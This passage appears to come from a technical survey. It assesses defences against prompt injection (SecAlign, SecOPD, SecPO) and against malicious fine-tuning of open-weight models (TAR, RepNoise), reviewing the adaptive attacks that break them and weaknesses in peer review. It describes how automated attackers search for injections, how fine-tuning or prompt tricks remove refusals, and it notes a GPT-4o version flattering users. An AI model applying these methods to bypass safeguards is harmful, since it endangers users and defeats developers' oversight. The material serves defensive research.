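*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, February 2026) reported a very different result for Meta SecAlign. Its program, AutoInject, trains a small language model to write injections. Most early attempts fail completely, so a success-or-failure signal gives the attacker nothing to learn from. AutoInject therefore uses another model to judge whether each new attempt looks more promising than the best one so far. Against Meta SecAlign 70B, it succeeded 21.88% of the time, while fixed templates never succeeded.

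Florian Tramèr worked on both this study and the one that reported 96%, so the gap probably doesn't reflect a disagreement about how to test. AutoInject used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and had 260 queries per case. The evolutionary search used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its maximum thinking budget, had 800 queries per case, and could also read the defended model's replies. A team that ran only AutoInject could honestly report that Meta SecAlign stops almost four in five adaptive attacks.

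Other evidence is closer to the higher figure. The attack algorithms that AI agents invented in *Claudini* worked every time on the larger Meta SecAlign model, though they had access to its weights and an easier goal. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) bypassed all eight defences they tested, each more than half the time.

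Some companies now use such attacks during development. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes adaptive attacks that run continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. This makes it harder for a new version to look secure merely because it has learned to resist older attacks.

### The defenders' reply

Sizhe Chen and David Wagner, who worked on StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign, accepted that these defences fail against strong attackers. Wagner had helped write the 2018 definition of an adaptive attack. In 2026 they and their colleagues published two new defences and tested both against attackers that learn from the defended model.

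In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) thought the problem was that earlier training judged each reply as a whole. Suppose a user asks for an explanation of biodiversity, and the data contains a planted request to add a sentence about winter. If the model explains biodiversity well but also adds the sentence, a single score for the whole reply doesn't show which part was wrong.

SecOPD scores every token separately. The model in training writes a reply to the attacked input. The original model then reads the same reply, but with a clean input that lacks the planted instruction. The score for token $z_t$ is

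$$A_t = \log \pi_0(z_t \mid x_{\text{clean}}, z_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid x_{\text{attacked}}, z_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi_\theta$ the one in training and $z_{<t}$ the reply so far. The words about biodiversity make sense without the injection, so they get good scores. The sentence about winter would be very unlikely without it, so its tokens get bad scores and become less probable.

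The main test used PISmith, which trains a new attacking model against each defence and allows it ten attempts per case. With Qwen3.6-27B as the base model, PISmith succeeded 97.9% of the time with no defence, 94.0% with Meta SecAlign and 9.0% with SecOPD. Average performance on ordinary tasks was 88.1%, the same as for the undefended model.

This result is surprising because SecOPD trains on simple, fixed injections much like those used for Meta SecAlign, so stronger training attacks can't explain the improvement. The team credits the detailed feedback. The model also learns from its own replies rather than from prepared ones, but PISmith still succeeded 61.2% of the time against a rival method that does the same with only one score per reply.

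The evidence that SecOPD protects agents is much weaker. The only test of this used AgentDojo's fixed attack, which succeeded 4.7% of the time against SecOPD and 5.5% against Meta SecAlign. The difference is about seven cases in 949, and Meta SecAlign had already looked secure in this kind of test.

### Training on stronger attacks

In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed both the training loss and the attacks. They argue that DPO limits the model by comparing it with the original model's behaviour on attacked inputs, which is the behaviour they want to remove. They would prefer to compare it with an ideal model that ignores every injection and otherwise behaves normally.

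No such model exists, but during training its behaviour is easy to work out. By definition, it responds to an attacked input as the original model responds to the same input without the injection:

$$\pi_{\text{ideal}}(y \mid x_{\text{attacked}}) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x_{\text{clean}}).$$

The developers planted the injections themselves, so they have the clean inputs. SecPO therefore keeps the DPO formula but replaces $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x_{\text{attacked}})$ with $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x_{\text{clean}})$. This gives more weight to examples where the injection would have changed the original model's reply.

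The SecPO team generated its attacks with a version of PAIR. One Gemini model proposes eight injections for a training example, the model in training replies to each, and another Gemini model scores the replies. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the model trains on the best injection found. The team did this for Llama-3.1-8B, then reused the injections to train Qwen3.6-27B without generating new ones. The table gives attack success rates for the Qwen model. SEP is a collection of text tasks with planted instructions, and the evolutionary search is the one from the study of twelve defences.

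| Test | No defence | Meta SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP, fixed attacks | 98.9% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| SEP, evolutionary search, 800 attempts | 100% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| SEP, TAP, 800 attempts | 100% | 90.1% | 12.5% |
| SEP, PISmith, 10 attempts | 98.1% | 94.0% | 1.8% |
| AgentDojo, fixed attack | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, evolutionary search, 800 attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |

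On SEP, Meta SecAlign and SecPO performed almost equally against the fixed attacks but differed by about 80 percentage points against the adaptive ones. In the last row, the search succeeded against the undefended model in 65 of 80 cases, against Meta SecAlign in 63 and against SecPO in seven. With so few cases, the true attack success rate against SecPO could plausibly be between about 4% and 17%, but even 17% is far below the rate for Meta SecAlign.

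The new model performed about as well on ordinary tasks as the undefended one. On AgentDojo, for instance, it completed 90.7% of them, while the undefended model completed 89.7%.

Figures from the two papers aren't directly comparable. In the SecOPD experiments, fixed attacks on SEP succeeded against Meta SecAlign 28.9% of the time, ten times the rate in the table, although the base model is the same. Differences in training or scoring may explain the gap. The SecPO team found that SEP's official scoring can count a reply as a successful attack just because the target word appears inside a longer word.

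### How far to trust the new results

The developers ran all of these attacks themselves. Chawin Sitawarin, who built the evolutionary search for the study of twelve defences and is also one of SecPO's developers, helped them with that attack. His help makes a badly implemented attack less likely, but the test still isn't independent. SecOPD appeared in August 2026 and SecPO in October, so outsiders have had little time to examine either.

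Meta SecAlign looked secure until someone used a stronger attack, and SecOPD may have the same problem. SecOPD's headline figure of 9.0% comes from PISmith alone, which was the weakest of the three adaptive attacks on SecPO's Qwen model. PISmith succeeded 1.8% of the time on that model, compared with 13.3% for the evolutionary search. SecOPD's developers say that future attacks may break it and that they don't claim to have solved prompt injection.

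The three main attacks on SecPO all use language models that write injections and learn from the results. The tests used different search programs from the one used in training, which is a fair way to check for memorisation. But TAP and PAIR work in similar ways, and human attackers may find approaches that none of these programs would try. An attacker could also use the SecPO paper to design an attack around its training method.

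SecPO's threat model also has a gap, because it assumes that attackers can't use the model's weights, which the team has published. The team argues that a simple filter can catch gradient attacks because they produce unreadable text, and it reports improved resistance to GCG, a gradient attack. But an attacker with the weights could also search privately for readable attacks, with as many attempts as they like.

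The remaining successes suggest that such an attacker might start with injections that resemble the user's task. On DTaP, a large set of agent tasks with strong fixed injections, attacks succeeded against SecPO in 7.6% of 1,838 cases. The rate was 12.3% when the planted instruction closely resembled the user's task. In one such case, the user asks for a diagnosis and the injection asks for a wrong but plausible one. SecPO resisted that attack, but it might be harder for a model to ignore than an unrelated request to send an email.

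Both defences also depend on the surrounding software to separate trusted text from untrusted text. Neither protects an agent that has to decide whether an instruction in an email is legitimate, and neither is designed to stop jailbreaks.

### What more computing power buys

SecAlign's developers knew in 2024 that training on optimised attacks might work better, but they ruled it out because they estimated that running GCG at every step would take thousands of hours on a graphics processor, even for a small training set. Ordinary SecAlign training of a 7-billion-parameter model took eight hours, and a different training method that took 40 hours lowered GCG's success rate from 15% to 9%.

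SecPO made training on optimised attacks practical by searching for them with commercial language models, which can handle many requests at once. Training the 8-billion-parameter model took 18 hours on 16 H200 processors, or 288 processor-hours. That figure excludes the cost of using Gemini. The search made 240 attempts at each of 19,157 training examples, or about 4.6 million injections in total.

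Training the second model takes much less compute because it reuses the saved injections. Training Qwen3.6-27B on them took 56 processor-hours, although it is more than three times as large as the first model. If this works for other models too, one well-funded group could produce strong attacks for everybody to train on. But attackers could study the same data and look for attacks it leaves out.

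An attacker needs far less computing power to break one target than a defender needs to train a model. Nasr and colleagues allowed 800 queries per case, but their search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200, so running it for longer would help little. They think many independent searches would do better, as would a search that makes better use of parallel attempts. SecPO's 8.8% is the result of one search with 800 queries per case, and we can't infer from it what 20 separate searches would achieve.

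A larger model isn't necessarily easier to defend. When an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model were given the same Meta SecAlign training, the GCG attack succeeded more than twice as often on the larger one.

### Which training carries over to new attacks

Training a model on simple, fixed injections, with one score for each whole reply, protects it against other simple injections but little else. StruQ and Meta SecAlign both stopped most handwritten attacks that were absent from their training data, so they had learned something more general than a list of phrases. But attackers who could learn from the model's replies broke both defences almost every time.

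Nasr and colleagues draw a parallel with images and say that training has produced meaningful robustness only when the attacks were optimised inside the training loop. Results from 2026 suggest that this rule is too strict for prompt injection. SecOPD trained on simple fixed attacks, and SecPO's Qwen model trained on attacks that a program had optimised against a different model. Both did far better than Meta SecAlign against adaptive attackers. R2D2 shows that regenerating attacks during training isn't enough for robustness if they all come from one method.

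The effectiveness of this training seems to depend on both the loss and the choice of attacks. In the SecPO experiments, training on optimised attacks reduced attack success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, depending on the test, and the new loss reduced them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. He and colleagues also got much better results when they rewarded their attacking model for variety, but they changed how they trained the defended model at the same time.

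Some training also helps against automated attackers it was not designed for, at least when the prompt injections are written in ordinary text and the software marks which text is untrusted. The evidence for jailbreaks is much less encouraging. Circuit Breakers was meant to work against any attack, but it failed on every HarmBench request in the adaptive test. Even with SecPO, a patient attacker succeeded in seven of 80 agent cases, which is too many for an assistant that can send money or delete files without asking.

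## Training open-weight models to resist malicious fine-tuning

SecAlign, Circuit Breakers and similar defences train a model to withstand hostile text. Anyone who has the model's weights can undo this with further training. A few steps of fine-tuning are often enough to stop a model from refusing harmful requests, so the attacker doesn't need a clever prompt.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, describe other safeguards that developers lose once a model's weights are public. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for misuse and suspend accounts. People who run their own copy can switch the filters off, and the developer can't see what they do with it. The developer also can't undo a faulty release. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version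 flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so the company restored the old one. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded over three million times a month.

The developer has to finish the defence before release. The attacker can then study the released model, choose the training data and settings, and train for as long as the budget allows. If an attempt ruins the model, the attacker can start again from a fresh copy. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning will undo any safeguard, and that developers can only hope to make this laborious.

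### TAR: training against simulated attackers

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied adversarial training to this problem. Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. To protect against misuse of hazardous knowledge, it repeats three steps 750 times:

1. Fine-tune copies of the model on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker might.
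2. Measure how much of the safeguard survives in the copies.
3. Adjust the original model so that the same attacks would achieve less, while keeping its ordinary abilities.

In symbols, TAR looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{tamper}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_2\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

where $a(\theta)$ stands for the weights after attack $a$ has changed them. The first loss is low if the safeguard survives the attack, the second is low if the model stays useful, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance. Mądry and colleagues' training for image classifiers has a similar form, but it takes the maximum over all allowed changes to an image. TAR takes an average over a sample of short attacks, so it gives no special weight to the worst one.

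The choice of the first loss mattered. When the team tried to raise the attacker's training loss, the model learned to make it spike in the first few steps and then fall again. They got better results by rewarding the model for making its predictions on hazardous text as uncertain as possible throughout the attack.

The team tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Guessing would score 25%. On the biology questions, the original model scored 70.5% and the TAR model 28.1%. Averaged over 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, the TAR model scored 35.2% and a model protected by the best rival method scored 61.3%. TAR also lowered scores on general knowledge questions by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the three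 subjects.

Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR was less resistant to fine-tuning with some learning rates (the size of each training step) that it had not been trained against, and to methods such as LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They also found that TAR did little to preserve refusals. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time on a TAR model and 72.5% on an ordinary one.

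### RepNoise: scrambling what the model knows

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, tried to leave the attacker nothing to recover. They suspected that ordinary safety training only hides harmful abilities, which would explain why fine-tuning brings them back so quickly. Their method, RepNoise, minimises

$$L_{\text{harmless}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,L_{\text{harmful}}.$$

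The first term keeps the model good at harmless text. The second pushes the model's internal states on harmful text towards random noise, so that later training has less structure to build on. The third makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers.

Without its noise term, RepNoise mostly changed the model's last layers and failed against stronger attacks. With the term, it spread the changes through the whole network. The protection disappeared when the team prevented RepNoise from changing the earliest layers.

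In the main test, the team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat, with and without RepNoise, on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful questions and answers at three learning rates. A classifier then scored the models' answers from 0 (harmless) to 1. The undefended model scored between 0.47 and 0.74, and the RepNoise model between 0.08 and 0.13. RepNoise hardly reduced performance on general benchmarks. It also resisted training on categories of harm that the team had left out of the defence, such as violence or invasions of privacy.

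Those categories still came from the same dataset. When Rosati and colleagues attacked with a different set of harmful questions, the defence could fail. It could also fail if the attacker used more data or searched more thoroughly for good settings. They called a defence viable if an attack takes more training steps than the attacker can run. That standard is reasonable, but testing six combinations of settings can't establish how many steps an attacker needs.

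### The same attacks, run again

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested both defences on models released by the defences' developers. The team, which included Nicholas Carlini, stayed mostly within the original threat models and checked its work with the developers. Many of its changes to the original tests were ones an attacker might make by accident.

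| Change | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Five runs of the original attack, each with new random choices | At two of three learning rates, the most harmful run matched the undefended model | For each of three attacks, the best run restored biology accuracy to over 60% |
| Widely used training software instead of the developers' own | About as vulnerable as the undefended model | Attacks generally succeeded more reliably |
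| Fine-tuning on harmless text only | 100 examples largely restored harmful answers | Harmless biology text largely restored hazardous knowledge |

The original figures fell within the range that Qi and colleagues found over five runs. But the RepNoise code always used the same order of training examples, so its developers never saw how much the results could vary. This variation matters because an attacker can run the fine-tuning five times and keep the most harmful model.

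The team also worked out why some attacks on TAR had failed. The first few steps of fine-tuning produced enormous gradients, which probably damaged the model before it could learn anything. With a training schedule that avoided this instability, fine-tuning recovered most of the hazardous knowledge in every run. TAR's developers had run into a similar problem when choosing their loss function. As with gradient masking in image classifiers, the defence had mostly disrupted one way of searching for a harmful model.

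Researchers could get more correct biology answers from an early TAR model without retraining it. The model scored near 25% on the biology questions in the standard test, but over 45% when they put the same questions in its usual chat format and read its full answers. A later version fixed this but too often refused to answer harmless biology questions.

The harmless-text result is the strongest evidence against any claim that a defence removes information. If 100 harmless examples restore a harmful ability, most of that ability must still have been in the model. Developers might do better to keep the knowledge out from the start. Casper and colleagues report that filtering whole scientific fields out of the training data seems to give more durable protection, because an attacker then has to supply the missing knowledge. But results vary, and filtering did not work well for gpt-oss.

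Averages had also made TAR look safer. The earlier version of its paper that Qi and colleagues examined reported 28 attacks, and the two that used LoRA largely broke the defence. Suppose two attacks restore accuracy to 70% and the other 26 leave it at 25%. The average is then about 28%, close to guessing, although an attacker who picks either of the two recovers nearly all the accuracy that the defence had removed.

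### What happens when the attacker keeps training

Qi and colleagues studied only two defences, and a developer could reply that better ones have appeared since. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed fifteen defences, twelve of them published since 2025. Of the fifteen, twelve try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, and the other three try to make the model useless if someone teaches it such behaviour.

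All fifteen defences are designed to stop a limited attacker. Some protect the model against changes to its weights or internal states up to a certain size. Others scramble the harmful information the model contains before release, make harmful training also reduce the model's abilities, or simulate a short attack. TAR, for instance, simulates 64 steps, but a real attacker could take 6,400.

The team tested six of the defences on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Each run made three passes over the same 9,000 harmful examples. At 21 points during each run, the team measured how harmful the model's answers were and how well it did on 600 ordinary questions.

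In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, but this does not show that every defence failed. The increases ranged from 0.022 to 0.520 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a defence that let harmfulness rise by only 0.022 has arguably worked. The comparison with undefended models is more informative. The defences made almost no difference on Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, where the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one reached 0.528.

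Other combinations gave more varied results at the same learning rate. Ability here is the average share of ordinary questions answered correctly.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness after training | Ability at release | Ability after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | At most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

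Vaccine, which trains a model to keep refusing despite disturbances to its internal states, failed completely in this test, since the attacker ended up with a harmful model that was also more capable. CTRAP is meant to make the model collapse under harmful training, but capability fell by only seven points, which an attacker seeking harmful information may not mind.

VAA gives extra training to the safety examples that a model forgets most easily. After the attack, Qwen3 was about as accurate as guessing on questions with four options, so the attacker gained little. On Zephyr, VAA kept harmfulness low at every checkpoint and every learning rate. But even before the attack, the defended Zephyr was much less capable than the ordinary one (0.425 against 0.664), so few developers would want to release it.

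Each combination used only one random seed. This matters most for VAA on Zephyr, the defence that survived, because it has withstood only three runs and Qi and colleagues found that repeating an attack can reverse the result. The attack could also have lasted longer or used more varied data.

### An attack paper that changed its claim

Those results come from the October 2026 version of the paper, which claims that resistance usually erodes under longer training and lists the exceptions. The May version made the much stronger claim that a unified adaptive attack broke every defence mechanism.

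These claims need different evidence. To support the May claim, the researchers would have to show that the attack works against every kind of defence and leaves the model useful. The October experiments don't show that, because they include none of the defences that work mainly by scrambling harmful information, such as RepNoise, and because VAA held up on Zephyr. They also don't use an adaptive attack as Athalye and colleagues defined it in 2018. The team deliberately used the same ordinary attack on every defence and varied only its length, so that nobody could attribute the results to a cleverer attack. This makes the failures more striking, since an attacker who designed the training around a particular defence could presumably do better.

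A reviewer who relied on the May version might have rejected a new defence because its whole approach was supposedly broken. Attack papers that generalise from their results therefore need as much scrutiny as defence papers. A successful attack on one implementation of a defence doesn't prove that the underlying idea must fail.

A reviewer should also ask whether the attackers built the defence properly. Zloczower and colleagues trained all their defended models themselves, mostly with the developers' code. One method was designed to remove knowledge about biology, and they had to adapt it to make models refuse harmful requests. The adapted version's failure is weaker evidence against the original method.

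### Putting a price on removal

Since nobody expects a safeguard to last forever, a useful paper would report how much effort it takes to remove one. Qi and colleagues compare this to the rating of a burglar-resistant safe. A TL-15 rating means the safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A buyer therefore knows what protection to expect, though there is no guarantee that nobody can open the safe.

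Training steps are a poor unit for such a rating, because a step can involve eight examples or 64, on a small model or a huge one. The total number of arithmetic operations would be better. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. In the longest attack by Zloczower and colleagues, the model saw eight examples of at most 512 tokens in each of 3,375 steps, or no more than 13.8 million tokens. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that comes to about

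$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.38 \times 10^{7}) \approx 6.6 \times 10^{17}$$

operations. A data-centre graphics processor that manages $2 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second would finish within an hour. A defence that made this attack ten times as expensive would still fail within half a day on one processor.

An estimate of the resources an attacker needs should include failed attempts and the search for good settings, but only one person has to spend them. Casper and colleagues say that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight models to disable their safeguards, and anyone can download a modified model that somebody else shares. Increasing the resources an attack requires therefore protects less here than against spam, where the sender must spend them on every attempt.

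Papers from 2026 supply parts of such a rating. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) defines resistance as the number of updates an attack needs to bring the model's loss on harmful data down to a chosen level $\epsilon$:

$$T(\theta) = \min\{\,t : L(\theta_t) \le \epsilon\,\}.$$

Any such number applies only to the attacks it covers, so the developer has to specify which weights the attacker may train and by what method. A claim about how much compute an attack needs must also include any work the attacker does before training starts.

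*TamperTest*, a testing framework, measures safety and ability throughout fine-tuning and summarises resistance in a single figure, which makes defences easier to compare. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) counts the arithmetic operations used by the target, the attacking model and the judge, but it studies attacks that use prompts, not fine-tuning. Zloczower and colleagues plot harmfulness against the amount of text the attacker has trained on, but they give no total for computing time. Their early measurements also come from runs planned for the full length, so they don't show the least training an attacker would need. Measurements of the computing time needed to remove a particular safeguard, including the search for settings, are still hard to find.

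Any estimate of the resources needed to defeat a safeguard would also have to cover the easiest method, which may not be fine-tuning. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* tested two attacks that need very little computing power and no training. Against defences built to survive fine-tuning, they raised attack success rates from under 10% to between 16% and 97%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run their own copy of a model can often manipulate its prompts or internal states with far fewer resources than retraining requires. A developer might therefore report truthfully that fine-tuning away a safeguard takes a month of computing, even if another method can get around it in an afternoon.

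## Whether reviewers catch weak evaluations

Reviewers could have raised many of the weaknesses that attackers found in published defences. Leading conferences had accepted all thirteen of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues later bypassed. To judge whether peer review applies the strict standard, we need to look separately at conference rules, reviewers' requests and area chairs' decisions. A reviewer can ask for an adaptive attack that no rule requires, and an area chair can then recommend accepting the paper without one.

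### What the rules require

Among the large conferences, USENIX Security and ACM CCS have the most detailed rules for papers on the security of machine learning. The table compares what their calls for papers required in 2026.

| | USENIX Security | CCS |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Required | Required, unless the authors justify leaving it out |
| Tests that match the threat model | Not mentioned | Required |
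| Code and data | Due with the paper, or an explanation | Due with the paper or up to three days later, or an explanation |
| Rebuttal period | A week | Three or four days |
| Changes after the decision | Two weeks, mainly for changes to the text | Seven or eight weeks, for minor experiments too |
| Adaptive attacks | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

USENIX repeats the threat-model rule in its guidance for 2027 and again leaves out adaptive attacks. The general reviewing criteria of NeurIPS and ICML don't mention them either. Both security conferences already give several paragraphs of advice on machine learning, so they could add a sentence requiring adaptive attacks.

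The CCS rule about matching tests to the threat model comes closest to requiring adaptive attacks. If a paper's threat model includes an attacker who has read the paper, a test with a fixed list of attacks doesn't match it, and a reviewer can cite the rule. But the authors write the threat model and can choose a weaker attacker. CCS also asks for threat models that could occur in practice, "not based on unrealistic assumptions", a phrase authors could quote to a reviewer who insists on an attacker with full knowledge.

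Both conferences ask authors to describe the attacker, the parts of the system exposed to attack, and the attack's generality and practicality. Generality and practicality suit attack papers better than defence papers. A defence paper could describe all four well and still test its defence only against old attacks.

Reviewers may also miss an adaptive attack that appears only in an appendix. Neither conference requires them to read optional appendices, where authors often put extra experiments.

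### From a reviewer's request to a decision

ICLR's public records are the obvious place to look for training-based defences that failed peer review because of missing or weak adaptive attacks. We can't infer the reason from a rejection alone, because reviewers may ask for a stronger attack while the area chair rejects the paper for being badly written or too similar to earlier work. The two ICLR 2020 cases that Eykholt and colleagues describe show what reviewers wrote, which is weaker evidence than a rejection explicitly based on the lack of an adaptive attack. We don't know how often, if ever, area chairs have given that reason for rejecting a training-based defence.

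A count of such decisions would miss any papers that were withdrawn because their authors couldn't run the attacks that reviewers wanted. According to ICLR, authors withdrew 5,042 papers in total in 2026, about a quarter of the valid submissions.

The 2026 scores are also hard to interpret. Midway through the discussion period, somebody released the identities of many authors, reviewers and area chairs, and people began to pressure reviewers. ICLR stopped the discussion, restored all scores to what they had been before the rebuttals and gave every paper a new area chair, who had to judge what would probably have happened if the discussion had continued. If an author ran a good adaptive attack during the rebuttal and persuaded a reviewer to raise a score, the final score doesn't show it. ICLR says the relation between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to that in earlier years.

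The reviews of one defence against prompt injection show how a request for more adaptive analysis can get lost. *CachePrune* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that needs no retraining. When a language model processes a prompt, it stores intermediate results in the KV cache. CachePrune uses a few examples to find the stored values that contribute most to the model following instructions in untrusted text, and sets about 0.5% of the values to zero. In one test on Llama 3, this reduced the attack success rate from 27.86% to 7.44%.

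The team submitted the paper in October 2025 to the shared reviewing system used by ACL, a leading conference on language processing. It was a resubmission, and the team had asked for new reviewers and a new area chair because they thought the previous ones might not know the field. One of the three reviewers noted that the paper mentioned adaptive attacks in an appendix, but complained that the body of the paper contained little analysis of how an attacker might get round the pruning. This was the last of four weaknesses the reviewer listed.

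Wang and colleagues replied that getting round CachePrune would be difficult because it works on the model's internal values and doesn't look for suspicious wording. They pointed to their tests with different kinds of injection. They suggested that an attacker could, hypothetically, get round the defence by breaking into the software and changing which values CachePrune removes.

That reply is unconvincing because the attacker's text determines what goes into the cache, so an attacker could search for text that still works after the pruning. Circuit Breakers also acted on a model's internal states, and an adaptive attack still broke it. Wang and colleagues ran new experiments to answer two other complaints, but answered this one only with an argument and existing results.

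None of the reviewers responded, although the authors asked them to several times. The area chair summarised the main concerns as the comparison with training-based defences, the possible effect on reasoning and the method's reliability with few examples. The area chair wrote that the authors had dealt with these, did not mention adaptive attacks, and recommended "Borderline Conference". That score is half a point below a clear recommendation for the main conference and half a point above one for *Findings*, a companion publication. The recommendation isn't a final decision, so we can't infer from it whether ACL accepted the paper.

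The new comparison with training was limited. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on eight examples, the same number that CachePrune used, and attacks on it succeeded 8.05% of the time. SecPO used 19,157 training examples. Giving fine-tuning and CachePrune the same data is fair in one sense, but the result is weak evidence of what a fully trained defence can do.

All three reviewers chose a confidence level meaning that they had not carefully checked details such as the mathematics or the experimental design. Someone did notice that the adaptive analysis was thin, so the problem in this case was that nobody insisted on a better answer. This is only one case, and the paper did include some adaptive attacks.

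### Two results that could not be true

Reviewers sometimes miss much more obvious problems. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) describes two defences for image classifiers, accepted in 2023 and 2024, whose published figures were mathematically impossible.

Carlini's *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that the 2024 defence, Sabre, was claimed to be three times as robust as the best existing defence. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to eight steps per pixel value, it was supposed to cut the success rate of the best attacks from 29% to 11%. That would have been an improvement of 18 percentage points, while the best entries on RobustBench improved by about eight points between 2020 and 2024. The Sabre paper contained no analysis of adaptive attacks.

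A reviewer didn't need to design an attack to see that something was wrong. The paper reported over 60% accuracy on MNIST's handwritten digits when an attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Consider a plain grey image $g$ in which every pixel is 0.5. No pixel in any image $x$ can be further than 0.5 from that value:

$$\max_i\, |x_i - 0.5| \le 0.5.$$

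An attacker who may change each pixel by 0.5 can therefore turn every test image into the same grey square. A classifier $f$ has to give that square some label, say "7", and it will then be right only for the images that really were sevens. Whatever the classifier, its robust accuracy cannot be higher than its accuracy against this one attack:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \Pr\big(f(g)=y\big) \;\le\; \max_c\, \Pr(y=c),$$

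where $y$ is the correct label and $c$ is any of the ten digits. If all ten digits are equally common, the limit is 10%. They are not quite equally common in MNIST's test set, where 1,135 of the 10,000 images are ones, so a classifier that calls the grey square a "1" could reach 11.35%.

Choosing labels at random doesn't help the defender. If the classifier labels the square "1" half the time and "7" the other half, its expected accuracy is the average of the shares of ones and sevens, which can't exceed the larger share. This argument assumes that the system must give a label. A system that can reject suspicious images could reject the grey square, but its authors would then have to report how many ordinary images it also rejects.

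Another result in the same paper was just as suspicious. The classifier's accuracy was 83% on unaltered images and 94% under attack. The developers attributed the increase to their defence removing noise from the images. Carlini points out that an attacker can always leave the image unaltered, which would hold accuracy to 83%. An attack that leaves accuracy at 94% is therefore less effective than no attack.

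The 2023 paper claimed that an attacker succeeded only about 30% of the time when allowed to change each pixel by 2.5, although no pixel can change by more than 1. With a limit of 1, an attacker can replace any picture with any other, so the attack must succeed every time unless the classifier gives every image the same label.

The same paper claimed that an attacker who could overwrite the central 90% of an image couldn't fool the classifier. An MNIST image has 28 by 28 pixels, and the outermost ring, one pixel wide, contains 14% of them. The attacker could therefore control nearly the whole image, including almost all of the digit. Pasting the centre of a picture of a 3 over a picture of a 7 would turn the 7 into a 3, so the classifier should no longer label it a 7.

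Carlini picked these papers because they were bad, so we can't use them to estimate how often reviewers miss such errors. But Eykholt and colleagues counted only four papers on defences against evasion attacks across IEEE S&P and USENIX Security in 2023. If this paper is among them, at least one of the four was published with an impossible result.

### Three repairs and three breaks

The impossible figures in the Sabre paper came from errors in the code that tested the defence. The code wrongly applied BPDA, a technique that replaces a troublesome gradient with an approximation, so the attack followed bad directions. When Carlini removed BPDA by changing one line, the defence's accuracy under attack fell to 0%.

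The developers answered that the code they first released was incomplete, and sent a new version with a step that rounds pixel values. The published paper didn't describe this step. The developers said they had left out such details to save space, since they weren't fundamental to the method. Carlini thought this made no sense. If Sabre needed the rounding to resist attack, the paper should have described it, and if not, the original version should have resisted attack without it.

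This time the code left out BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation) for the rounding step, where an attacker needs it because rounding makes the ordinary gradient useless. Carlini added it by changing one line and broke the defence again.

The developers then said that their fix needed a further adjustment for CIFAR-10. Carlini emailed them six times in six weeks to ask what it was, and also asked the conference's programme chairs for help, but got no description or code. He published his account in early May 2024, two weeks before the conference. Later that month the developers sent another version, which changed about 300 lines, again without documenting the changes in the paper. Carlini disabled one line and broke the defence a third time.

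The developers responded to the criticism and eventually provided code. But they were repairing the defence after reviewers had accepted it, and each repair produced a different defence from the one in the paper. Even if the third repair had worked, the reviewers would still have based their decision on false results.

Carlini says he doesn't expect perfect defences. Most defences in security get broken eventually, usually by an interesting new attack, and he would not blame reviewers for failing to think of one. He does blame them for overlooking errors that anyone could find with simple arithmetic, and thinks they either lacked the necessary knowledge or had too much work.

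### Time, expertise and chance

Both of Carlini's explanations are plausible. ICML asked its 2026 reviewers to have the research experience of a second-year graduate student and two papers as a primary author in any related area. It aimed to give each reviewer five or six submissions. Carlini has said that he needs two days to judge an image defence, though he has broken more than 30 published ones. At that rate, an unpaid reviewer with six such papers would need 12 days.

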